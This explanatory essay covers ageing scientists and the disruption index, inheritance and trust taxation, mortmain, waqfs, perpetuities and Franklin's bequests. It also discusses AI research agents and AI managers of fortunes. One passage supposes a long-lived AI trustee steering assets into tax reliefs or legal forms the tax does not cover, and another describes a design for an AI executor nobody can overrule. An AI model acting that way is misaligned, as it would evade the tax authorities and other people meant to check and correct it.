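A profession with many older scientists might also change more slowly. *Aging Scientists and Slowed Advance* (Cui, Wu and Evans, 2022), an early draft of a larger study, tracked about 1.1 million researchers with careers of at least twenty years. The average age of the papers a scientist cited rose by about a month with each year of their career. Scientists also criticised younger colleagues' work more than chance would predict, and fields with a larger share of older scientists took up new topics more slowly. Ageing usually came before the slowdown, but the study could not establish that it was the cause.

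The final version appeared in *Science* in May 2026, covers 12.5 million scientists and distinguishes two kinds of originality. Steimer (2026) reports in *New research shows scientific innovation narrows as scientists age* that as scientists get older, they become more likely to connect ideas that nobody had linked before and less likely to replace established ideas with new ones. The researchers also compared early drafts of papers with the published versions and concluded that older reviewers push younger authors towards older references, according to the University of Pittsburgh's news site Pittwire (2026). This is fairly direct evidence of gatekeeping, although reviewers are sometimes right to ask for an older reference.

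The claim about replacing ideas relies on the disruption index, which scores a paper by how later papers cite it:

D = (N₁ − N₂) / (N₁ + N₂ + N₃)

N₁ is the number of later papers that cite the paper but none of its references, N₂ is the number that cite both, and N₃ is the number that cite only the references. The idea is that a paper that replaces its predecessors will be cited without them.

Larrègue and Gingras (2026), in *The disruption index does not measure scientific innovation*, point out that a paper can get a high score with only three citations. If two later papers cite only the paper itself and one also cites its references, its disruption score (D) is 1/3. When they reanalysed the data by country, Iraq and Nigeria ranked highest, with positive scores for more than half of their papers. The figure for China, whose scientists are about as young, was 27%. This suggests that the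 index measures something other than how much papers overturn ideas, such as local citing habits.

Larrègue and Gingras also dispute a result that bears on whether retirement can replace death as a way to make room for new ideas. In 1994, US universities had to stop forcing professors to retire at 70, and Cui and his co-authors argued that American scientists cited older work as a result. The difference from Britain in the age of cited work was only about 0.3 years and was statistically significant in just two years. When Larrègue and Gingras extended the series, they found that references had been getting older in both countries for decades, with no change in the trend after 1994. France, Germany and Switzerland still make professors retire at a fixed age and do not score higher on disruption than the United States.

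That criticism seems right about the index and about 1994. It also weakens Baten (2025), who found across 28 million articles that teams with more beginners are more disruptive. But there is other evidence that age matters. Packalen and Bhattacharya (2019), in *Age and the Trying Out of New Ideas*, analysed the text of 20 million biomedical papers and found that younger researchers build on new ideas more often, especially when they work with an experienced senior author. Averages may hide part of the decline. According to Ohio State University's *Scientists hit their creative peak early in their careers*, the least innovative researchers tend to stop publishing early, which makes those who remain look better as a group even while each becomes less innovative.

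Being open to new ideas is also different from being able to spread them. Cheng and Weinberg (2024), in *Old and Connected versus Young and Creative*, found that a young scientist's ideas catch on most among close contacts, who are often young too. Beyond those contacts, people adopt more ideas from mid-career scientists, who are better connected. A field that lost all its older members at once would lose many of the people who carry new ideas from one group to another.

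Some scientists also seem to avoid the decline. In *The Longevity of Innovation*, Lin, Risha and colleagues (2026) measured how quickly scientists move into new fields as they publish. Those who kept moving were about as likely to write a highly disruptive paper late in their careers as specialists were at the start of theirs. The study uses the same doubtful index, but its result is consistent with what happened after the stars' deaths, when experienced people who were new to the subject brought in the fresh ideas.

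### Would an AI reviewer favour established ideas?

Journals and funders could hand some of their decisions to AI agents, which would have no reputation that depends on an old theory and no former students to protect. But the models behind them learn what good research looks like from existing papers.

Research ideas generated by AI systems provide some evidence of where this leads. In *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration*, Tang and Yang (2026) had five language models in five different agent set-ups produce 219,655 ideas across 12 fields. Each attempt started from five related papers, and most of the agents could search for more. The agents were instructed to produce novel ideas, in one case ideas "unlike anything seen before". Tang and Yang then converted ideas and papers into points in a space where similar texts lie close together.

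| Measure | AI-generated ideas | Human papers |
|---|---|---|
| Average distance from one another within a research area | 0.554 | 0.599 |
| Distance from the five starting papers | 0.322 | 0.410 |
| Share of the next year's most common topics covered | 28.5% | 36.5% |

The AI-generated ideas were more alike, stayed closer to their starting point and matched less of what scientists later studied. Four of the five models were fairly small, and stronger ones have come out since. Larger models alone may not solve the problem, though, because the ideas from GPT-5.4, the only large commercial model tested, were the most alike.

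A model that rarely proposes unusual ideas might still recognise them, since proposing ideas is a different task from judging them. If its judgment were also biased against unusual ideas, however, the effect could spread much further than any human reviewer's. The average star in the study of early deaths had about seven subfields, while a single model could review for thousands of journals at once. Authors could also test drafts on the same model before submitting them and drop whatever it marked down, much as outsiders avoided the human stars, so many unusual ideas would never reach an editor.

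Replacing the model every year or two would help because each new model could learn from recent work, whereas the paper a human scientist cites most usually dates from about two years before their own first publication, according to Pittwire. But the recent literature would contain the papers the previous model had accepted and fewer of those it had rejected. A new model could therefore pick up the old one's preferences from the published record, even if nobody copied the old model's memory or instructions.

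Testing an AI reviewer for this bias would be hard. An editor could give a model an early paper on continental drift and see whether it recommends publication, but the model's training data already shows that geologists later accepted the theory. A fair test needs ideas that have not yet been proven right or wrong, and the results may take ten years.

### AI as an outsider

AI systems that do research have the advantage of having no career to protect. The geologists who first backed the idea that continents move were mostly senior people whose careers could survive being wrong. An AI agent can pursue a disreputable idea without risking its next job, and it can move between fields more easily than even those human scientists who change fields often. But the laboratory that pays for the agent still has a reputation and a budget to protect, so it may be as cautious as established scientists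 when it chooses which problems the agent works on.

The agent's need for the incumbents' help depends on how a field checks its results. Software can verify each step of a suitably written mathematical proof, so an AI system that proves a theorem needs little goodwill from the subject's leaders. Tang and Yang also found AI-generated ideas more tightly clustered than human papers in all of the 12 fields except mathematics. In medicine, a newcomer has to ask established people for laboratories, patients and grants.

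A successful newcomer can become the incumbent. If one persistent AI agent answered most of a subfield's important questions for twenty years, other researchers might stay away, as they did from subfields led by the most eminent scientists. They entered those subfields after the scientist died, but the agent would not die. Its owner could move it to another subject, but would have little reason to while it was still producing results.

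### Keeping fields open without deaths

Fixed terms for journal editors and grant panels are the most familiar remedy. They would have directly affected only six of the 452 stars, so they would mainly help by limiting the stars' allies. A panel can replace all its members every three years and still draw them from one circle of co-authors. Funders would need to check for this, and they can use publication records to do so.

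Reserving money for outsiders addresses deterrence more directly, because they know before applying that they will be considered. The *Science* study's proposals include more independent support for young scientists and easier moves between institutions, according to Steimer. A quota based on age alone would miss most of the people who entered after a star's death, since they were experienced. Funders could instead identify outsiders as Azoulay and colleagues did, by the share of a scientist's earlier papers that belong to the subfield. Other fields would lose some of these scientists' work, however.

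When grants are allocated partly at random, reviewers have less influence because they only reject unsound proposals, and a draw picks the winners from the rest. Suppose 60 equally good proposals pass, half of them from outsiders, and there is money for 20. If the panel marks every outsider down slightly, a strict ranking gives all 20 grants to insiders, while a draw gives outsiders ten on average. A draw wastes information where reviewers can tell the best proposals from those that are only sound. It becomes more attractive if one AI model reviews for many funders, since the same slight bias would otherwise decide the close cases at all of them.

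Funders could also use several AI reviewers, but this helps only if the reviewers make different mistakes. Suppose each of three reviewers would reject a good but unorthodox proposal 60% of the time. If their judgments are independent, all three will reject it about 22% of the time (0.6³). If they are copies of one model and always agree, all three will reject it 60% of the time. Models from different companies probably fall somewhere in between. In Tang and Yang's data, AI ideas were less varied than human papers, and comparing ideas from different models instead of pooling all the AI ideas closed only about a third of that gap.

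If a funder averages its reviewers' scores, a proposal that one reviewer loves and two dislike will lose to one that all three find acceptable. To benefit from reviewers' disagreements, the funder would have to set aside at least part of its budget for which one strong recommendation is enough to fund a proposal.

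## Inheritance and the division of fortunes

Unlike a leading scientist's reputation, a fortune can be passed on to others. The effect of an owner's death on a fortune therefore depends on who receives it, how much the state takes and what the new owners do with the rest.

When the owner of a fortune dies, the state takes a share in many countries, and the heirs may divide the rest. They may then spend their money faster than the person who made it did. Control also passes to someone else, which matters even when the fortune stays in one piece. For example, a founder's daughter may sell the family newspaper or change its politics.

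### From one generation to the next

A simple formula combines division, tax and spending. Each child's share, as a multiple of what the parent started with, is

e^((r − s)G) × (1 − t) / n

Here r is the fortune's yearly return, s is the share the owner spends each year, G is the length of a generation in years, t is the estate tax rate and n is the number of heirs. The exponential gives the fortune's growth while the parent owns it, and the rest of the formula gives the fraction of the grown fortune that each heir receives.

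Suppose the return exceeds spending by 3 percentage points a year (r − s = 3%), a generation lasts 30 years, the tax is 40% and every owner has two heirs. The fortune grows to e^0.9, or 2.46 times its original size. Tax reduces this to 1.48, and each heir gets half, about 0.74 of what the parent started with. After five generations, or 150 years, each of the 32 heirs has 0.74⁵, or about 0.22, of the original fortune. An owner who never died and had the same returns and spending would have e^4.5, or about 90, times the original.

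| Arrangement | Each heir's share after one generation | After five generations |
|---|---|---|
| Two heirs, 40% tax | 0.74 | 0.22 |
| Two heirs, no tax | 1.23 | 2.8 |
| One heir, 40% tax | 1.48 | 7.0 |
| One heir, no tax | 2.46 | 90 |
| Owner never dies | 2.46 (no heir) | 90 (no heir) |

At these rates, each heir ends up richer than the founder unless the fortune is both taxed and divided. Even tax and division together don't prevent this if the return exceeds spending by more than about 4 percentage points.

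The single heir in the table is roughly the eldest son of an English landed family. Until a reform in 1925, English land passed to the eldest son if the owner left no will, whereas the French civil code of 1804 reserved part of the estate for every child. If an eldest son paid no tax, the fortune could go on growing as if his father had never died. But the son was a different person, who might improve the estate or gamble it away. Inheritance by the eldest son changes the owner without shrinking the fortune, while equal division also splits it into smaller ones.

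The example leaves out economic growth, investment losses and marriage between rich families. If the economy grew 2% a year, it would be about 20 times its original size after 150 years. The undying owner's share of it would have grown about 4.5-fold, and each heir's share would have shrunk to about 1% of the founder's. If owners have a 1% chance each year of losing everything, only about 22% of those who never die will still have their money after 150 years. If both children marry people with equally large inheritances, each couple has 1.48 times what one parent started with, as if there had been a single heir.

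### What heirs do with the money

Sweden recorded the wealth of its whole population for several years around 2000, so economists can measure how inheritance changes inequality. Elinder, Erixon and Waldenström (2018), in *Inheritance and wealth inequality*, studied 168,000 people who died between 2002 and 2004 and their 475,000 heirs. They added each heir's inheritance to the heir's wealth at the end of the year before the death, which gives the effect before heirs spend any of the inheritance. The Gini coefficient, a standard measure of inequality that is 0 when everyone owns the same amount, fell from 0.80 to 0.75, and the richest tenth's share of all the heirs' wealth fell from 55.9% to 52.3%.

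Swedish heirs in the richest tenth inherited 193,000 kronor on average (about $29,000), compared with 64,000 for those in the fourth tenth from the bottom. But inheritance more than doubled the wealth of the poorer group and added only about 5% to that of the richest, so the gap in kronor widened while the relative gap narrowed. The relative gap also narrowed because heirs in Sweden do not inherit debts.

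In Danish records, bequests also increased absolute inequality of wealth but reduced relative inequality. Boserup, Kopczuk and Kreiner (2016), in *The Role of Bequests in Shaping Wealth Inequality*, compared people whose parent had died with people whose parent had not. One to three years after the death, bequests made up 26% of the heirs' average wealth and had increased the variance of wealth, an absolute measure, by 33%.

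But the equalising effect fades. When Elinder and colleagues allowed for heirs' behaviour, by comparing them with people who would inherit a year or two later, the Gini coefficient fell by 4% instead of 7%. *How Do Inheritances Shape Wealth Inequality?* (Nekoei and Seim, 2021) compared Swedes who lost a parent between 2000 and 2004 with others of the same age and education who lost one about eight years later. After seven years the average heir had used up half of the inheritance, while heirs who were already rich, or who had inherited a great deal, still had almost all of theirs. Someone at the 99th percentile owned 26 times as much as the median heir before the inheritances arrived and 22 times as much just afterwards, but the ratio then returned almost to its original level. A noisier series that covers a longer period suggests that inheritances increase inequality after about a decade.

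Higher returns, not greater thrift, explain the difference. Relative to the size of their inheritances, rich heirs used at least as much money each year as other heirs did to consume more and work less. Their returns covered this because they held more shares and property, while other heirs kept more in bank accounts and ran down the inheritance itself. In the formula, the two groups had a similar s but a very different r.

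For the rich heirs, r − s was close to zero over those seven years, so the worked example's 3% looks high for a human family. That figure may be more realistic for a fortune managed by an AI agent, which has no household to support. The agent would still have to pay for computers, though, and the people it serves will probably want an income.

These studies compare heirs with other heirs and leave out the parents, who would have kept the money if they had lived, so they provide little direct evidence of how unequal a society without death would be. But Nekoei and Seim found that, of the heirs who were in the richest 1% before they inherited, only about 10% had parents in the richest 1%. Most of the largest fortunes must therefore have passed to people who were not yet that rich, which would not have happened if the parents had lived.

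### How much tax heirs pay

Elinder and colleagues found that Sweden's inheritance tax, abolished at the end of 2004, had made heirs' wealth slightly more unequal because poorer heirs paid more in proportion to what they owned. Redistributing the revenue could have reversed this effect. According to Nekoei and Seim, only the tax on rich heirs affects inequality in the long run, since other heirs' inheritances largely disappear. They expect the US tax, which applies to about 0.2% of estates, to reduce long-run inequality by about as much as the Swedish tax, which applied to about 34%.

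That conclusion assumes that rich heirs actually pay the tax. *Erbschaftsteuer vor Gericht* (Rath, 2026) explains that in Germany, an heir who keeps an inherited business going for at least five years and holds its payroll steady pays no tax on 85% of the inherited wealth. For a business worth €20 million, that leaves €3 million to tax at 19%, or less than 3% of the whole. With a 3% tax instead of the example's 40%, each of two heirs would receive about 1.2 times what the parent started with, so the family's fortunes would grow despite being divided.

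For business inheritances above €26 million per heir, the authorities must check whether the heir could pay the tax without endangering the firm. Germany's Constitutional Court heard a case about the exemption in October 2026, and Rath expects less to change than many people thought.

### When an AI agent manages the fortune

Under present law, an AI agent cannot own property. It can act only through people, companies or trusts, in which trustees hold property for beneficiaries. Whether death breaks up a fortune it manages therefore depends on the legal owner, not on the agent.

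If the owner is a person, the state still taxes the estate at death and the heirs divide what is left. But all the heirs may decide to keep the same agent, especially if it has better records of the family's affairs than they do. In the worked example, 32 descendants could each have an account holding 0.22 times the original fortune, with one agent managing the combined total of about seven times that fortune. If the agent also voted the shares, companies would in effect still be dealing with one large shareholder.

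If the owner is a trust or a foundation, estate tax may never apply. Perpetual trusts raised this problem long before AI, and several countries have responded with taxes that apply as if the owner had died.

### Germany's tax every 30 years

Germany taxes family foundations, which exist mainly to benefit one family, every 30 years as though their wealth were being inherited. The Lower Saxony tax office explains the rules in its official guidance, *Anleitung zur Steuererklärung § 1 Abs. 1 Nr. 4 ErbStG*. A foundation gets an allowance of €800,000. The rest is taxed at the rate that would apply to half of it, between 7% and 30%, as though two children were inheriting.

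A foundation with €20.8 million of taxable wealth, for example, would pay tax on €20 million at 23%, the rate for €10 million, for a bill of €4.6 million. It can spread this over 30 yearly instalments at 5.5% interest, or roughly €300,000 a year. Paid this way, the charge works more like a small annual wealth tax than a tax at death.

### Canada's 21-year rule

Canada taxes a trust's gains instead of its whole fortune. Every 21 years, a trust has to report its gains as if it had just sold its capital property at market value, according to the Canada Revenue Agency's *Income Tax Audit Manual*. Barrett Tax Law, a Canadian law firm, explains that the rule is meant to stop trusts from putting off this tax forever.

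Suppose a trust bought shares for $2 million and they are now worth $5 million. Half of the $3 million gain is taxable, according to CCH's copy of the official form. At an illustrative top rate of 50%, the trust owes $750,000, or 15% of the shares' value. A trust of any size owes nothing if its property has not risen in value.

Trustees can usually postpone the tax by transferring the property to the beneficiaries before the anniversary. The beneficiaries are then taxed on the earlier gain when they sell or die. Mathanda (2021) confirmed for the tax agency, in *2021-0883021C6 STEP 2021*, that the rule also doesn't apply to a trust in which all the interests have "vested indefeasibly", meaning nobody can take the beneficiaries' shares away.

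### Britain's ten-year charge

Britain charges most trusts up to 6% of their value every ten years. *IHTM42085*, a page in the internal manual of the tax authority HMRC, explains that the charges are meant to be comparable to a 40% tax once a generation. The founder therefore normally pays 20% when the property enters the trust, and the trustees then pay three charges of 6%.

This adds up to 38% in the first generation, but the founder pays the entry charge only once. In each later thirty-year period, the trust pays only the three 6% charges, which take about 17% of a fortune of constant value. The imitation therefore weakens over time, and is weakest for the longest-lasting trusts, where it is most needed.

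Many founders also avoid the entry charge by putting no more than the tax-free allowance into the trust, according to Aberdeen's *20 years on from the trust IHT shake up* (2026). Under the rules in HMRC's *IHTM42081*, trustees can deduct reliefs for businesses and farms before they work out the ten-year charge. In November 2025 the government announced a limit of £5 million per ten-year cycle on the charges for certain trusts with foreign property that used to be exempt, in *Capping Inheritance Tax trust charges for excluded property in trusts* (2025). With that limit, a trust holding £1 billion of such property would pay 0.5% instead of 6%.

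### Would these taxes work on an owner that never dies?

The table applies each tax to the undying owner in the worked example, whose fortune grows by 3% a year after spending. It uses the highest rates, ignores allowances and reliefs, and keeps the illustrative 50% income tax rate for Canada.

| Treatment of the fortune | Multiple of the original after 150 years |
|---|---|
| No tax | 90 |
| Canada: half of the gain taxed at 50% every 21 years | 38 |
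| Britain: 20% on entry, then 6% every ten years | 28 |
| Germany: 30% every 30 years | 15 |
| Estate tax of 40% every 30 years, one heir each time | 7 |
| Estate tax of 40% every 30 years, two heirs each time | 0.22 for each heir |

The German charge comes closest to an ordinary estate tax. In an economy that grew 20-fold over the same period, a fortune that paid it would slowly shrink relative to the economy, whereas one that paid the British or Canadian tax would grow relative to it. None of the three taxes fully offsets the lack of division among heirs. To hold the fortune at its original size, a government would have to take 59% every 30 years, and to match what each of two heirs receives, it would have to take 70%. A tax that heavy could force trustees to sell family firms and would give founders a strong reason to move their money abroad.

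The main advantage of all three taxes is that they are timed from a fixed date rather than from anybody's death, so it makes no difference whether a person or an AI agent manages the property. But the trustees also know the date decades ahead, and an agent that stayed in its role for a century could prepare for it better than a series of human trustees. It could shift the fortune towards assets that qualify for relief, or look for a legal form that the tax does not cover. PwC, the accounting firm, describes one such form, a Swiss family foundation that its managers had run from Germany since 1959. The German tax office charged it the 30-year tax, but Germany's highest tax court cancelled the bill.

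Companies are a larger gap in these taxes. A company run by an AI agent has no such anniversary, so the taxes would reach its wealth only if a trust or family foundation owned the shares.

### A new person in control

After paying any of these taxes, a trust has less money, but the same agent can go on managing the rest under the same instructions. An heir might have sold the firm, given the money away or quarrelled with the founder's old allies. Canada's rule comes closest to putting someone new in control, but only when trustees avoid the tax by handing the property to the beneficiaries. The property then belongs to living people, who can dismiss the agent or spend the money, and who will eventually die.

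New owners are not always better than the old ones. In *Erbschaftsteuer*, Poelchau (2026) reports on a study suggesting that Germany's light taxation of business heirs can harm the firms they inherit, under a headline about a discount for unqualified children. An AI agent might well run a company better than the founder's least able son. The stronger reason to want a new person in control is that heirs often disagree with their parents about what the money is for. An agent that faithfully follows the founder's instructions would never raise that question, and the more capable it was, the longer it could keep managing a large fortune according to those instructions.

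At each anniversary when the tax is due, a government could also give every adult beneficiary the right to withdraw their share and manage it separately. This could bring in new people and divide the fortune without anyone dying, much as inheritance divides it among heirs. However, it would reduce the value of businesses that are worth more in one piece, and it would achieve little if the beneficiaries chose to leave everything with the agent and collect the income.

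## Endowments and trusts that outlive their founders

Founders have often tried to stop their heirs from dividing or redirecting a fortune. They gave land to monasteries, endowed soup kitchens, or left money in trust for descendants they would never meet. The usual modern form is the perpetual trust, which has no required end date and whose trustees follow the founder's instructions. Rulers and judges have dealt with such arrangements for most of a thousand years, and many of their difficulties came from instructions that nobody alive had the right to change.

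### Land whose owner never died

In medieval England, lords earned money when their tenants died. The heir paid a fee to take over the land. If the heir was a child, the lord could run the estate, keep the income until the child grew up, and sell the right to arrange the child's marriage. If there was no heir, the land went back to the lord, which lawyers called escheat.

A monastery never died, never left a child as heir and never ran out of heirs, so a lord whose tenant gave land to one lost this income for good. People called such ownership mortmain, from the French for "dead hand". In 1279 Edward I banned transfers of land to religious houses, and lords could seize land that changed hands anyway. The introduction to Internet History Sourcebooks Project's *Statute of Mortmain, 1279* describes the target as "immortal institutions". The king could license exceptions, and later kings increasingly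 sold licences to raise money. The 1860 edition of the Encyclopaedia Britannica still explained the licences by the income the crown lost from tenants "who can never be attainted or die". (To be attainted was to lose one's property after a conviction for a serious crime.)

The statute *Quia Emptores* (1290) dealt with a similar loss from ordinary sales. Until then, a tenant who sold land could make the buyer his own tenant, so the income from the buyer's death went to the seller instead of the lord. The statute let free tenants sell as they pleased but required the buyer to take the seller's place under the same lord (Sachs 2001). It also kept the ban on mortmain.

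Landowners had already found ways around the rules. Some gave their land to a monastery and took it back as the monastery's tenants, which Magna Carta prohibited, according to Catholic Answers. Others transferred land to a group of friends, who held it for the family's benefit and replaced members as they died. Because the group never died out, the lord collected nothing. This arrangement, called a use, was the forerunner of the trust. In 1391 Parliament extended the mortmain rules to uses, but only to those that benefited the Church and other permanent bodies. When Henry VIII's government proposed to ban new uses, the House of Commons was in uproar because landowners would have owed the old dues again, according to Tudor Times' *Landholding in Tudor England*.

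A persistent AI agent that receives a new model every year or two is more like that group of friends than a monastery. A law against owners that never die could fail to cover the agent for the same reason, since each of its parts is short-lived.

### The waqf

Permanent endowments came to hold a large part of the Middle East's economy. A waqf was an endowment under Islamic law that used property nobody could normally sell to fund a service chosen by its founder, such as a mosque, a school or a soup kitchen. *The Provision of Public Goods under Islamic Law* (Kuran 2001) traces the waqf's popularity mainly to fear of confiscation. Rulers regularly seized private wealth, but a waqf was sacred, so a ruler who took one looked impious. Six of Egypt's rulers tried to confiscate major waqfs in the two and a half centuries before the Ottoman conquest of 1517. They mostly failed, chiefly because judges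 resisted.

The founder of a waqf could also use it to protect his family. He could appoint himself as the first manager, draw a salary, employ relatives and name his successors. He could keep an estate whole or disinherit a daughter, even though Islamic law reserves two-thirds of an estate for specified relatives. Of the waqfs registered in Turkey in the eighteenth century, only 18% were purely charitable, while 75% served both the founder's family and outsiders, and 7% served the family alone.

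Property that entered the system tended to stay there, so the total grew. Kuran collected these estimates:

| Place and date | Land held by waqfs |
|---|---|
| Turkey, 1923 | Three-quarters of arable land |
| Algeria, mid-nineteenth century | Half of agricultural land |
| Tunisia, 1883 | A third of agricultural land |
| Greece, 1829 | About a third of the country's area |
| Iran, around 1923 | A seventh of cultivated land |
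| Egypt, around 1923 | An eighth of cultivated land |

In principle, the manager had to follow the founder's instructions exactly. If the founder had specified that a farm grow cabbages, the manager could not plant apple trees. If trade routes moved and left an endowed inn empty, he could not spend its income on a port, or even on another inn. Ottoman founders usually authorised a list of changes, but the manager could normally use this power only once. In 1552 the wife of Suleyman the Magnificent founded a charitable complex in Jerusalem, which owned 26 villages and ran a huge soup kitchen. In 1789 some of its employees wanted a money changer to handle the growing volume of cash, but the manager refused because the founder had not provided for one.

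Many managers and judges were more flexible than this. A seventeenth-century mosque in Palestine lost its congregation when the local people moved away, and a jurist allowed its endowment to go to another mosque because that seemed reasonable. Some scholars conclude from such cases that the waqf adapted well enough. Kuran replies that bending the rules was slow, risked lawsuits and taught generations of officials to disregard the law. It also damaged the waqf's reputation, which made it easier for governments to eventually confiscate the property. He argues that the waqf's rigidity held back the region's economy. That is hard to prove, and he admits that European trusts had similar faults to a lesser degree. But the waqf's history supports the narrower point that a lawful way to change instructions is much better than relying on officials to bend them secretly.

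Kuran also explains why founders wanted strict rules. They could not supervise a manager after they died, and a manager with wide discretion could steal. In an economy that hardly changed in a lifetime, rigid rules seemed less of a problem than theft.

### A life in being plus 21 years

English judges limited founders' control as early as the fourteenth century, and from the late seventeenth they developed the rule against perpetuities. New York still has the classic version in its Consolidated Laws, where *Rule against perpetuities* makes a gift valid only if it must vest, if at all, within 21 years of the end of "one or more lives in being". A gift vests when it becomes certain who is entitled to it, and a life in being is a person already alive when the gift takes effect.

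Suppose Anna's will leaves a house in trust for her son Tom for his lifetime, and then to Tom's first child to reach 21. Tom has no children yet.

1. Tom is alive when Anna dies, so he can serve as the life in being.
2. Any child of Tom's will be born before he dies or within a few months afterwards. (The law allows for the pregnancy.)
3. Every such child will therefore reach 21, or die younger, within 21 years of Tom's death. The gift is valid.

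Suppose Anna had written 30 instead of 21. Tom could die when his only child was one year old, and nobody would know for another 29 years whether that child would inherit. Under the classic rule, that possibility makes the gift to the child void from the start.

The rule against perpetuities limits how long it can remain uncertain who will benefit from a trust. It does not directly limit how long the trust lasts, but once all the beneficiaries are known adults, they may be able to agree to end it. The rule therefore usually limits the founder's control as well.

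Human lives suit this purpose because a founder can know the people alive in her day and judge what to entrust to each of them. The extra 21 years cover the childhood of the next generation. If the youngest person whose life counts is a newborn who lives to 90, the limit is 111 years. Founders can extend the limit by choosing healthy babies from long-lived families, though New York forbids naming so many people that it would be unreasonably hard to prove when the last one died.

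If a court ever accepted an AI agent as a life in being, this time limit would fail, because the 21 years that start at that life's death would never begin. Lawmakers can avoid the problem by setting a fixed number of years instead. England and Wales have used 125 years for most new trusts since a reform in 2009, and many US states adopted 90.

### How American states competed for trusts

Several US states have since raised the limit on how long a trust can last so high that it has little effect, and others have dropped it. They did so because of a federal tax on transfers that skip a generation. Congress introduced the tax in 1986 with an exemption of $1 million per person, which rose to $15 million in 2026, according to the law firm Gislason's *500 Year Trusts in Minnesota*. A founder can put the exempt amount into a trust, and no estate or generation-skipping tax is due on that money or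 its growth for as long as the trust lasts, so a state that allows longer trusts also extends the exemption. If the trust grew by 3% a year after spending, $15 million would become about $1.26 billion in 150 years.

*Perpetuities or Taxes* (Schanzenbach and Sitkoff 2006) found that states which abolished the rule against perpetuities before the generation-skipping transfer tax existed gained no extra trust business at first, but gained a lot after 1986. Sitkoff and Schanzenbach (2005) estimated that abolition had raised a state's trust assets by about $6 billion on average by 2003, when the average state had $19 billion. Across the 17 states involved, roughly $100 billion had moved. The Volokh Conspiracy, a blog by legal scholars, calls this figure an understatement because the data covered only trustees under federal banking regulation. But the data could not show how much of the money was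 in perpetual trusts, as *The Lurking Rule Against Accumulations* acknowledges.

South Dakota has been especially successful at attracting trusts. Its trust companies held $370 billion in 2019, according to Dakota Free Press (2020), and employed only 390 people, or nearly $1 billion per employee. They held $814 billion by the end of 2024, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in Dakota Free Press' *Tax Dodgers Stashing $814 Billion in South Dakota Trusts* (2025). Not all of this is in perpetual trusts. The state had 114 trust companies in 2026, 45 of them private, according to the South Dakota Division of Banking's *Division of Banking Industry Overview* (2026).

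The table shows how much the limits now differ between states. Its entries come from the New York statute, *West Virginia Code §36-1A*, Mercer Advisors' *What changed with Minnesota's dynasty trust law in 2025?*, Chambers' *Private Wealth 2026* for Texas, and the lawyer Aaron Hall for the last three states.

| State | Limit |
|---|---|
| New York | Lives in being plus 21 years |
| Texas | 300 years |
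| Minnesota | 500 years since 2025, previously 90 |
| West Virginia | 1,000 years for trusts created since July 2025, previously 90 |
| Nevada | 365 years |
| South Dakota, Alaska | None |

Nine state constitutions forbid "perpetuities", but five of those states have laws allowing perpetual or nearly perpetual trusts, and those laws may be invalid. Horowitz and Sitkoff's *Unconstitutional Perpetual Trusts* argues that the bans were aimed at entails, which kept land passing down one family line, and that a perpetual trust has the same effect.

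The law professor Ray Madoff objects more to the result of perpetual trusts than to their legal form. In ABA Journal's *States’ Repeal of Rule Against Perpetuities Creates US Aristocracy, Law Prof Says*, she points out that an ordinary trust shrinks as its trustees pay out money, whereas founders of perpetual trusts can discourage payouts. Taxing these trusts periodically, as if an owner had died, would shrink the fortunes but leave the founders' instructions in force.

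### Benjamin Franklin's 200-year gifts

Benjamin Franklin, who died in 1790, left £1,000 each to Boston and Philadelphia. The cities were to lend the money at 5% interest to married craftsmen under 25. He calculated that each fund would reach £131,000 after a century. The city would then spend £100,000 on public works and lend out the remaining £31,000 for another hundred years, when he expected it to reach £4,061,000. He divided that sum between the city and the state, "not presuming to carry my views farther".

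The table converts Franklin's projections at about $4.44 to the pound, roughly the rate when he died. The Boston figures come from *Franklin Foundation v. Attorney General* (Supreme Judicial Court of Massachusetts, 1993), and the Philadelphia figures come from Philanthropy Roundtable's *What "Miracle of Compound Interest"?*.

| | Projected for each city | Boston | Philadelphia |
|---|---|---|---|
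| First payout | $444,000 | $322,490 | $133,076 |
| Final value, about 1990 | $18 million | $4.65 million | About $2 million |

Both funds fell far short of Franklin's projections, even before allowing for two centuries of inflation. The Philadelphia fund grew by about 3.2% a year until its first payout in 1907. The remaining $39,274 then grew by about 4.8% a year, close to Franklin's 5%, so most of the shortfall arose in the first century. Apprenticeships were dying out, and good borrowers could find cheaper loans elsewhere. Towards the end of the first century, almost nine in ten Boston borrowers left their co-signers to repay the loan, according to Chris Carosa's *Ben Franklin Trusts* (2017). Boston made its last loan to a craftsman in about 1886.

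People kept having to adapt the plan. Franklin had put Boston's selectmen and three ministers in charge, but the city no longer had selectmen. Swett's *Guide to the Franklin Fund records* explains that a court appointed nine managers in their place in 1904. The managers used the first payout to build a technical school. Between 1960 and 1990, the Boston fund lent money to more than 7,000 medical students, according to Mental Floss. Franklin had intended the loans for craftsmen, but the medical students were also young people starting out in a profession.

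Franklin also required the money to be spent after 200 years, Billy Penn (2023) reports, and let people alive at the time choose what to spend it on. Philadelphia first planned to use its share to promote tourism. After a public outcry, a panel recommended training young people in trades and applied science instead.

### An executor that cannot refuse

Until now, the dead have depended on living people to carry out their wishes. Franz Kafka told his friend Max Brod to burn his manuscripts, but Brod published them. In *Afterlife Delegation Protocol*, Hu and Long (2026) ask what would happen if the executor were an AI agent that nobody could overrule. Their project is a speculative design, a detailed mock-up of a possible future that people can react to. The public can draft a will on a working website and test it in simulation, but the researchers have not activated an agent for anyone who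 has died.

In the design, a person describes their wishes to an AI interviewer and can revise them over several weeks. When the person dies, witnesses and official registries confirm the death. Anyone can challenge the claim, and a single authenticated sign of life cancels the process. The agent then receives the money and starts work on a blockchain, a shared record kept by many computers so that no single operator can alter it. It pays for its own computing and never spends more than its investments earn. The will stays fixed even if the agent's model changes. The agent can be stopped only by a method its founder approved in advance, such as a vote by descendants or a court's decision.

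Hu and Long report a few early requests:

- One participant wanted the agent to maintain their social media photos forever and retouch the bad ones: "I don't want to look worse dead than I did alive."
- A participant from a Chinese tradition of honouring ancestors wanted the agent to bless the grandchildren each year at the Qingming festival. The grandchildren would send it cryptocurrency as an offering, which it would spend on staying in operation.
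- Some Buddhist wills told the agent to keep giving and reciting scripture so that the author's future lives would benefit, although Buddhist teaching warns against clinging to existence.
- Christian participants wanted an agent that spoke about them but never as them. One asked whether it could go on making amends for a wrong they regretted.

Hu and Long report anecdotes and don't count how many people made each kind of request. The website also presents itself as a service for sale, which probably encourages people to ask for something. Still, most of the requests are modest. The danger comes less from the requests themselves than from having no one who can say, forty years later, that a request no longer makes sense.

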